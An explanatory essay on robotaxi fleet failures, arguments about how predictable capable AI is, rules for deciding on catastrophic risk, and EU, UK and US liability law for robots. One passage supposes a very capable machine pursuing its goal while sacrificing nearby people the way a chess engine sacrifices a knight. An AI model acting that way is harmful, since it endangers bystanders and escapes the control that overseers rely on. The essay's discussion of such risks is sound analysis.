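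Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. These measures address one shared trigger, a power outage. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports another on 4 July 2026, when cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco.

### A similar failure in Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) adds that, according to local media, some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, attributes the failure to a lost connection with Baidu's servers, which triggered a rule that makes a car stop where it is. Several other vehicles then ran into the stationary cars.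 Baidu still had not published the cause by September.

Stopping may be sensible when one self-driving car loses its connection on a quiet street, but not when 100 cars do it at once on a city's main roads. Testing one car at a time won't reveal this problem. A draft national standard in China would require cars to cope by themselves when the connection or the remote help fails.

### Two opposite conclusions

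The failures in San Francisco and Wuhan were large but not catastrophic. Whether robots and other AI systems could cause something much worse depends partly on how capable they become. Two arguments about the limits of prediction lead to opposite conclusions about how capable these systems will be.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can model an open environment or the human mind well enough to build a machine that masters either. They conclude that machines will never have general intelligence and so will never dominate people. Yampolskiy argues that nobody can fully predict a machine more intelligent than any person, and concludes that nobody can guarantee its safety.

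Landgrebe and Smith argue that the machine is incompetent because people can't model the world. Yampolskiy argues that a machine people can't model would endanger its owners. The two arguments don't strictly contradict each other, because Yampolskiy's only describes what would follow if such a machine existed.

Even if Landgrebe and Smith are right that machines can't have general intelligence, robots may still be deployed in places they can't fully handle, such as a busy street. Fjelland accepts their argument but expects a different harm, because people who rely on machines lose the skills to do without them. One of his examples is a fatal flight to Buffalo. When the autopilot switched itself off because the plane was losing lift, the captain pulled the lever instead of pushing it, and everybody on board died. A single crash is weak evidence of a general loss of skill. But if people are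 losing these skills, deployment becomes harder to reverse every year because fewer of them could take over from the machines.

### Predicting a chess engine

Chess shows how much of Yampolskiy's argument holds. Chess players have ratings, and if one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A spectator can be almost sure which chess engine will win a game without being able to predict the moves. An engine rated 800 points above its opponent should score about 99 per cent of the points on average. But even if the spectator could guess each of that engine's moves with a probability of one half, the chance of guessing 40 in a row would be about one in a trillion.

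However, the spectator could run the same engine with the same settings on a second computer and read off the moves. This is a problem for Yampolskiy's proof, which assumes that anybody who can predict all of a machine's decisions must be as intelligent as the machine. Yampolskiy could reply, perhaps rightly, that the spectator and the second computer together are as intelligent as the engine, but then the proof only applies to people without such help. A copy is less useful for predicting a robot, because it would need the same camera images as the robot, and these aren't available in advance.

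Yampolskiy agrees that outcomes can be predictable when actions are not, so we need to ask which outcomes. In chess there are at least three kinds:

- The engine will make only legal moves. We know this because the program that runs the game rejects all others, however clever the engine is.
- The engine will almost certainly win. We know this because we know its goal and its skill.
- One of its knights may or may not survive. Knowing that the engine will win hardly helps here, because it will sacrifice the knight whenever that improves its chances.

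People who live near a very capable machine could be in the knight's position. If the machine's goal doesn't take their safety into account, they may not be safe even if we can predict that it will achieve that goal. Yampolskiy similarly writes that there are infinitely many ways to reach any desirable state of the world, and that most of them have bad side effects.

Chess also has a complete list of legal moves, which an open environment lacks. The laws of physics rule out some things, such as a machine turning lead into gold with ordinary chemistry, but they permit nearly everything people fear. Engineers therefore have to add their own limits, like a speed limiter.

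Yampolskiy concludes that AI can be made safer but not perfectly safe. This is probably true, but it is also true of ordinary tools such as ladders. It is not a reason to ban a particular machine until somebody shows how much harm the machine could do and how likely that harm is.

### Can machines cope with something new?

Landgrebe and Smith make the testable prediction that machines will fail when given sequences of tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes) that did not occur in their training data. They think high test scores hide this weakness because many of the test questions were already in the training data.

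Landgrebe and Smith's main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had often failed to solve and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. It also found that several companies' models could reproduce some of the official solutions, which suggests that these had been in their training data. Leaked solutions make a model look better than it is, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct answers, which makes it look worse. On SWE-bench Pro, a newer test that includes unpublished code, leading models at first scored about 23 per cent, compared with more than 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith concede that part of this gap arose because the new problems were harder, and that bad tests don't prove their thesis.

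Leaked answers can't explain how AI solves a problem that nobody had solved. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes it as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof the next day.

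Alpöge had guided Claude for months, so the proof doesn't show what a machine can do alone. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he chose the simpler setting where the search began, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The 377 results that OpenAI published in October are better evidence of what a machine can do without such guidance, because most came from a single prompt.

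The prediction has therefore failed in mathematics, but mathematics is not an open environment. Its rules don't change, nobody gets hurt by a wrong attempt, and the machine can get feedback from a checker on whether it has succeeded. Landgrebe and Smith could add that mathematics isn't a complex system, and that they claimed only that complex systems are beyond mathematical models.

Long software tasks are somewhat more open. AI agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and along the way they are likely to meet errors and old code that nobody warned them about. But an agent can usually undo its mistakes if it works on a copy. Landgrebe and Smith point to failures after companies deployed AI-written code, including outages at Amazon in March 2026, but they accept that language models are very effective in programming if people carefully review the output.

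Driverless cars are the best test, because a street is an open environment and a car can't undo a collision. Waymo's crash rates are low, and Baidu's robotaxis had driven more than 240 million kilometres without a human driver by the summer of 2026, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). But The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep encountering situations they have no set response for. Remote workers can advise the cars, and Waymo chooses where the cars drive.

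Self-driving cars show that a machine can often act adequately in an open environment for a limited purpose, though it sometimes fails badly. This isn't general intelligence, so Landgrebe and Smith could still be right that machines will never have it. But they have already been wrong about what machines can do with unfamiliar material, so a regulator would be unwise to skip a safety measure because of their claim that no machine will ever be capable enough to need it.

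### Three rules for catastrophic risk

Suppose that robots would prevent 60 deaths a year in some country, but that a fault they all share could one day make them kill 10,000 people. Should the country allow them?

A *precautionary* rule forbids deploying the robots until somebody shows that the catastrophe is impossible or extremely unlikely. Its advantage is that nobody needs to know the exact probability. But refusing the robots also means 60 deaths every year, and the rule treats these deaths as less important only because they are already normal. Opponents of the rule can also usually think of a catastrophe that the robots might prevent, so if we applied the rule to both choices, it would forbid both deploying the robots and refusing them.

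Delaying deployment can lead to many avoidable deaths if a company's safety claims are true. Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026) reports that Baidu's founder says its robotaxis' safety record is about ten times better than that of human drivers. If human drivers kill 100 people a year in a region and the robotaxis would kill ten, a year's delay would lead to 90 more deaths. However, the tenfold figure is Baidu's own, and a good record on ordinary crashes is weak evidence of how often a whole fleet will fail.

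An *expected-value* rule counts the deaths on both sides. If p is the chance of the catastrophe in any one year, the country should allow the robots when

10,000 × p < 60

or when p is below 0.6 per cent. The trouble is that nobody knows p. Ten years without a catastrophe would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that p is below 26 per cent. To bring the bound down to 0.6 per cent, the country would have to wait 500 years. Engineers can estimate p from what they know about the software and the network instead, but then the decision depends on a number that they can hardly check.

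A catastrophe that would end the society poses a further problem, because the risk accumulates over time. A country with a 0.6 per cent chance of ruin every year has only a 55 per cent chance of lasting a century. As in the coin gamble with non-ergodic wealth, an average over many imaginary countries may look fine even though a single country can't expect to survive in the long run.

Under a *trial-and-error* rule, the country tries the robots, watches them, and corrects what goes wrong. This requires neither a proof of safety nor a value for p, and it is how people have made most machines safe. But it works only if people can survive the first failure. It also fails if the danger appears only at a large scale, as with Waymo's confirmation requests. Staged release doesn't fully solve this, because the last stage is always larger than anything the company has tried.

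Whether a country should deploy an unpredictable robot depends largely on whether it can withdraw the robot later. Suppose a new robot has a 90 per cent chance of preventing 100 injuries and a 10 per cent chance of causing 1,000. On average it causes ten more injuries than it prevents, because 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10. If the country can withdraw it after the first 50 injuries, the robot is no more predictable, but on average it prevents 85 more injuries than it causes, because 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85.

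Trial and error is therefore reasonable where failures are small, visible and reversible, and an expected-value rule works well for ordinary crashes, because people can measure how often they happen. The case for precaution is strongest where many machines could fail together and do irreversible harm. Even then, a regulator can often restrict whatever could make them fail together and leave the machines on the road. For example, it could limit the size of a fleet to what its remote workers can handle on the worst day. If each car needs help once every ten minutes during a power cut, 20 workers who can together answer 40 requests a minute can support 400 cars. The company would have to hire more workers, or make its cars need help less often, before adding more cars.

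China's response was similar but blunter. After the failure in Wuhan, it suspended new robotaxi licences and stopped companies from adding cars to their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review* reports that some cities have since resumed issuing permits. In Wuhan, Baidu's service stopped for four months and returned in August to a few outlying districts, away from the busiest streets. If Baidu's safety figure is right, Wuhan's traffic was somewhat more dangerous during the months without robotaxis, but engineers also had time to look for a fault that could have stopped a much larger fleet.

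## Who answers for harm that nobody foresaw?

Taking robots off the road does not compensate the people they have already hurt. Whether those people receive any money often depends on negligence law, and so on what a reasonable person in the company's position would have foreseen. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, the victim may get nothing.

Suppose a removals firm props a tall mirror at an angle across the pavement. A delivery robot's camera and laser scanner both register the reflection as clear pavement, so the robot drives into the mirror, which falls and cuts a pedestrian's arm. The injury costs her £20,000 in lost wages and medical bills. The delivery company had bought the robot from a manufacturer, and neither company had tested it with a mirror.

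### The exact accident and the kind of accident

Negligence law doesn't usually require the defendant to have foreseen the particular accident. In the British case Hughes v Lord Advocate (1963), workmen had left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that severely burned him. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held the employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion wasn't.

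A year later, in Doughty v Turner, the Court of Appeal decided the other way. A worker had knocked a lid into a vat of molten liquid, and a chemical reaction that nobody knew about made the liquid erupt over a colleague. A burn from a splash was foreseeable, but the judges treated the eruption as a different kind of accident, so the employer didn't have to pay.

Lawyers still disagree about how to reconcile the two decisions. As with Waymo's failures, whether an accident was foreseeable depends on how much detail we use to describe it. Nobody had listed the risk that a removals firm's mirror would mislead two sensors at once, but everybody should have listed the more general risk that the robot would hit something its sensors misread. Roboticists have long known that laser scanners have trouble with mirrors and glass, so a court would probably call this kind of accident foreseeable.

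The pedestrian also has to show that somebody took too little care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula, under which it is negligent to leave out a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the loss. Suppose an ultrasonic sensor, which can usually detect glass, costs £30, or £30,000 for 1,000 robots. If the sensors would prevent one mirror accident over the life of the fleet, they would save £20,000, and leaving them out isn't negligent. If they would also prevent two similar accidents with glass doors and bus shelters, they would save £60,000, and leaving them out is negligent. A company that considers only mirrors will therefore underestimate what the sensor is worth.

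### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn create a deeper problem. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for something only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. The manual of an ordinary machine describes what the machine will do. Operators who switch it on accept responsibility for that behaviour, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does something else.
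3. A machine that keeps learning changes its behaviour while people use it, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.
4. So it isn't fair to hold either of them responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a robot pet that learns to gallop because this saves its battery, and then runs into a small child. He thought society would have to accept such gaps in responsibility or give up learning machines, and he considered giving them up unrealistic.

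Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3, because people can control a risk without controlling each movement. The manufacturer chose to sell a pet that could change how it walks, and it could have limited the pet's speed. A person who keeps a tiger can't predict when it will bite, but English law makes the keeper pay if it does. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) argues that the responsibility gaps autonomous systems seem to open are often not real, because developers and users remain partly responsible for what they do together with the machine. It mentions that Google readily accepted some responsibility after one of its self-driving cars hit a bus.

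A company can predict that its robots will injure somebody without knowing whom. If its 1,000 robots injure six people a year on average, and the injuries are independent, the chance that they will injure at least one person next year is 1 − e⁻⁶, or 99.75 per cent. The company can't then claim that it had no idea anybody would get hurt. Matthias rejected the reply that manufacturers can predict a machine's behaviour statistically, on the grounds that a statistic is no guarantee against errors, but that is the wrong test of whether a company could foresee harm.

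In interviews for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), some developers said they accepted a small chance of harm, but ultimately placed the main responsibility on their users. This doesn't help a pedestrian who wasn't using the robot and never agreed to the risk.

The argument for a responsibility gap is more convincing for blame than for compensation. A company may take every reasonable precaution and still injure somebody, in which case perhaps nobody deserves punishment. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that AI agents can't be criminals because they lack legal personhood, while their developers may have been unable to predict what the agents did. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) reports that no proposed solution to the gap in moral responsibility has won general agreement. But the law can require a company to pay without blaming it. Matthias mostly discusses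 moral responsibility and legal liability together, which makes this option easy to miss.

### Four ways to pay for an injury

A legal system can rely on negligence, or on *strict liability*, under which someone has to pay for harm even if they weren't careless. It can also set up a compensation fund or require companies to buy insurance.

| Rule | Who pays | What the pedestrian must prove | What a company gains by preventing injuries |
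|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Whoever was careless | Carelessness that caused a foreseeable kind of harm | A lot for known dangers, little for unknown ones |
| Strict liability for defects | The manufacturer | A defect that caused her injury | It avoids paying for injuries due to defects |
| Strict liability for operators | The delivery company | That the robot caused her injury | It avoids paying for any injury |
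| Compulsory insurance | The insurer of whoever is liable | Whatever the liability rule requires | Lower premiums, if they depend on its record |
| Compensation fund | Everybody who pays the levy | Usually only that a robot caused her injury | Little, if everybody pays the same levy |

Negligence is the hardest claim for the pedestrian to prove, because she has to find out what the companies tested and what experts knew about mirrors. If the manufacturer is strictly liable for defects, she only has to show that the robot was less safe than people are entitled to expect. That should be easy for a robot that drives into a mirror, but would be harder for one that braked as fast as any machine could and still hit a child. If the operator is strictly liable, she only has to show that the robot knocked the mirror over.

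Insurance matters if the company can't pay. If it has only £5,000 left and no insurance, she will get at most a quarter of her losses. A fund can pay even if the robot drove away and nobody knows whose it was. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau already pays victims of untraced drivers.

The rules also differ in whether they encourage companies to look for dangers that nobody has listed. Suppose the six injuries a year cost £50,000 each, and a search for unknown faults would cost £100,000 a year and prevent three of them. Under strict liability, the company would save £150,000 in compensation, so the search would pay for itself. Under negligence, if the victims couldn't prove that the company should have known about the faults, it would owe them nothing even without the search, so searching would only add £100,000 to its costs. If compensation came from a fund to which ten companies contributed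 equally, the search would save the company only £15,000 in levies.

This is a strong reason to prefer strict liability for unforeseen harm, but applying it only to robots could favour more dangerous technology. Suppose vans injure ten people for every six that the robots injure, and courts find the van drivers at fault in five of the ten van cases. If compensation is £50,000 per injury, the van companies pay £250,000, while the robot company pays £300,000 because it is liable for all six injuries, although its robots are safer. Applying strict liability to both would remove the van companies' advantage.

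Insurance works less well when many robots fail for the same reason. The robot company's injuries cost £300,000 in an average year, but if a faulty update injured 200 people in one morning, the bill would be £10 million, or about 33 years of average claims. An insurer may refuse to cover that much, so the law may have to combine insurance with a fund or a limit on the size of the fleet.

### The EU's new product liability rules

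The EU has chosen strict liability for defects. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers physical products and software, including AI systems that run in the cloud. It doesn't cover free, open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business.

The pedestrian could claim against the robot's manufacturer under this directive. Any claim against the delivery company would normally depend on national law, unless the company had built the robot itself. The manufacturer couldn't reduce what it owes her by blaming the removals firm for leaving the mirror there. A wheelchair user stranded in the road by the robot, however, could claim under the directive only if they suffered an injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or damage to property or data.

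The pedestrian doesn't have to explain how the robot's AI works. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, she only has to show that a defect is likely. The court must then presume a defect, although the manufacturer can try to prove there was none.

Under the directive's preamble, a company whose design lets a machine develop unexpected behaviour should still have to pay for any harm that results. This comes close to a direct answer to Matthias. The binding articles are less sweeping, since they only require courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it is defective. They also give the manufacturer a defence if it can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

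That defence would probably fail in the mirror case. Courts would judge it by the most advanced knowledge available to anyone, whatever the manufacturer knew, and experts knew about mirrors. A harder case would be a learned controller that fails because of an odd combination of light, rain and clothing. The manufacturer could argue that nobody can test every combination. The victim could reply that the defect was discoverable, since anyone who tested that combination would have found it. If courts accept the manufacturer's argument, the defence could excuse many of the failures most typical of learned controllers.

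Countries may also exclude the defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering. The same failure could therefore lead to compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

Manufacturers remain liable if software under their control, including updates and machine learning, makes a robot defective after the sale, or if they fail to supply updates needed for safety. They can still use the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect.

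The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text gave 9 December, but a 2026 correction changed it. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update could bring an older product under the new rules. This may be rare for robots, because the directive uses product safety law's definition of "substantial" where one exists, and the EU's machinery rules exclude changes that the manufacturer planned from that definition.

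Many countries are late in writing the directive into national law. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (Wolf Theiss, 2026) shows that Austria and Bulgaria still hadn't by late November. The EU withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that European lawmakers are split over whether to revive such rules. One question in that debate, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), is who should be responsible for harm during testing, before a product is on sale.

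### Machines that change after the sale

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery* (2023), which applies from 20 January 2027, aims to prevent injuries. It excludes cars and some household appliances but would probably cover the delivery robot.

Manufacturers must assess the hazards from a machine's "self-evolving behaviour", but only those foreseeable at the time of sale as part of its intended development. For behaviour that nobody foresees, the regulation sets limits. The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The machine must not change its own settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while it is learning.

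The robot that hit the mirror stayed within its task and space, so the first of these bounds would not have prevented the accident. A regulator could still invoke the general requirement that errors in the control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations.

The regulation requires an outside body to assess safety functions that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. It doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear whether the term includes a neural network that stops learning before it leaves the factory. A manufacturer can probably avoid this particular assessment by leaving safety to a simple runtime monitor that doesn't learn, which is a sensible design to encourage.

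The machine must also keep a record of safety software updates for five years after each upload, and data on its safety decisions for one year. One year seems too short, because the liability directive gives an injured person three years to sue after learning of the injury, the defect and who is liable, and the data may be gone by then. The regulation also reserves these records for showing the authorities that the machine complies, so it is unclear whether the pedestrian could use them in court.

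The EU amended the regulation in July 2026. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the AI Act's detailed requirements for high-risk AI will no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, confirms that the regulation's starting date has not changed. For about a year and a half, new robots may therefore have to meet only the general safety requirements, and not the additional ones on matters such as data quality and incident reporting. The British government expects few machines to need the additional requirements at first.

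### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make the roads safer overall. A car that drove into a mirror in the road would probably have done worse than such a driver in that situation, even if it had fewer accidents on average. How much a single failure like this matters under the Act depends largely on those principles.

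Each authorised vehicle must have a company responsible for how it drives. This responsibility continues after the sale, so it covers software updates and anything the vehicle learns. If the vehicle stops meeting the required standard, the government can suspend or withdraw its authorisation. A person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself.

An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. If an insured self-driving vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or could have foreseen the accident. If the owner failed to install a safety-critical update, the insurer still has to pay an injured pedestrian, but may be able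 to recover the money from the owner.

In 2025 the government planned to bring the 2024 Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, with pilot services from spring 2026. Both Acts are about road vehicles, so a pedestrian hurt by a pavement robot would probably have to rely on negligence or ordinary product liability.

### American recalls

In the United States, a manufacturer can generally sell a car without government approval if it certifies that the car meets federal safety standards. The main control comes after the sale. Under a law from 1966, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must tell the regulator, NHTSA, within five working days and repair the vehicles for free. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall, which the manufacturer can challenge in court.

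The regulator doesn't have to explain the defect or show that anybody foresaw it. In a 1975 case about General Motors truck wheels, a federal appeals court held that a record of failures could be enough to establish a defect. This rule suits learned controllers, because a fleet's failures may reveal a defect long before an engineer can find the cause.

The law applies the same test to a vehicle's performance whether a fault was there from the start, came from an update or developed through learning. Updates can both cause faults and fix them, as in Waymo's school bus recall. But NHTSA needs failures it can count, or at least a manufacturer that admits a problem, so it will often act only after someone has been hurt or endangered.

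A recall also doesn't compensate those people, who have to rely on insurance or sue, usually under state law. A robot designed for pavements probably isn't a motor vehicle under the 1966 law. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which has its own recall powers, usually handles household robots that prove dangerous.
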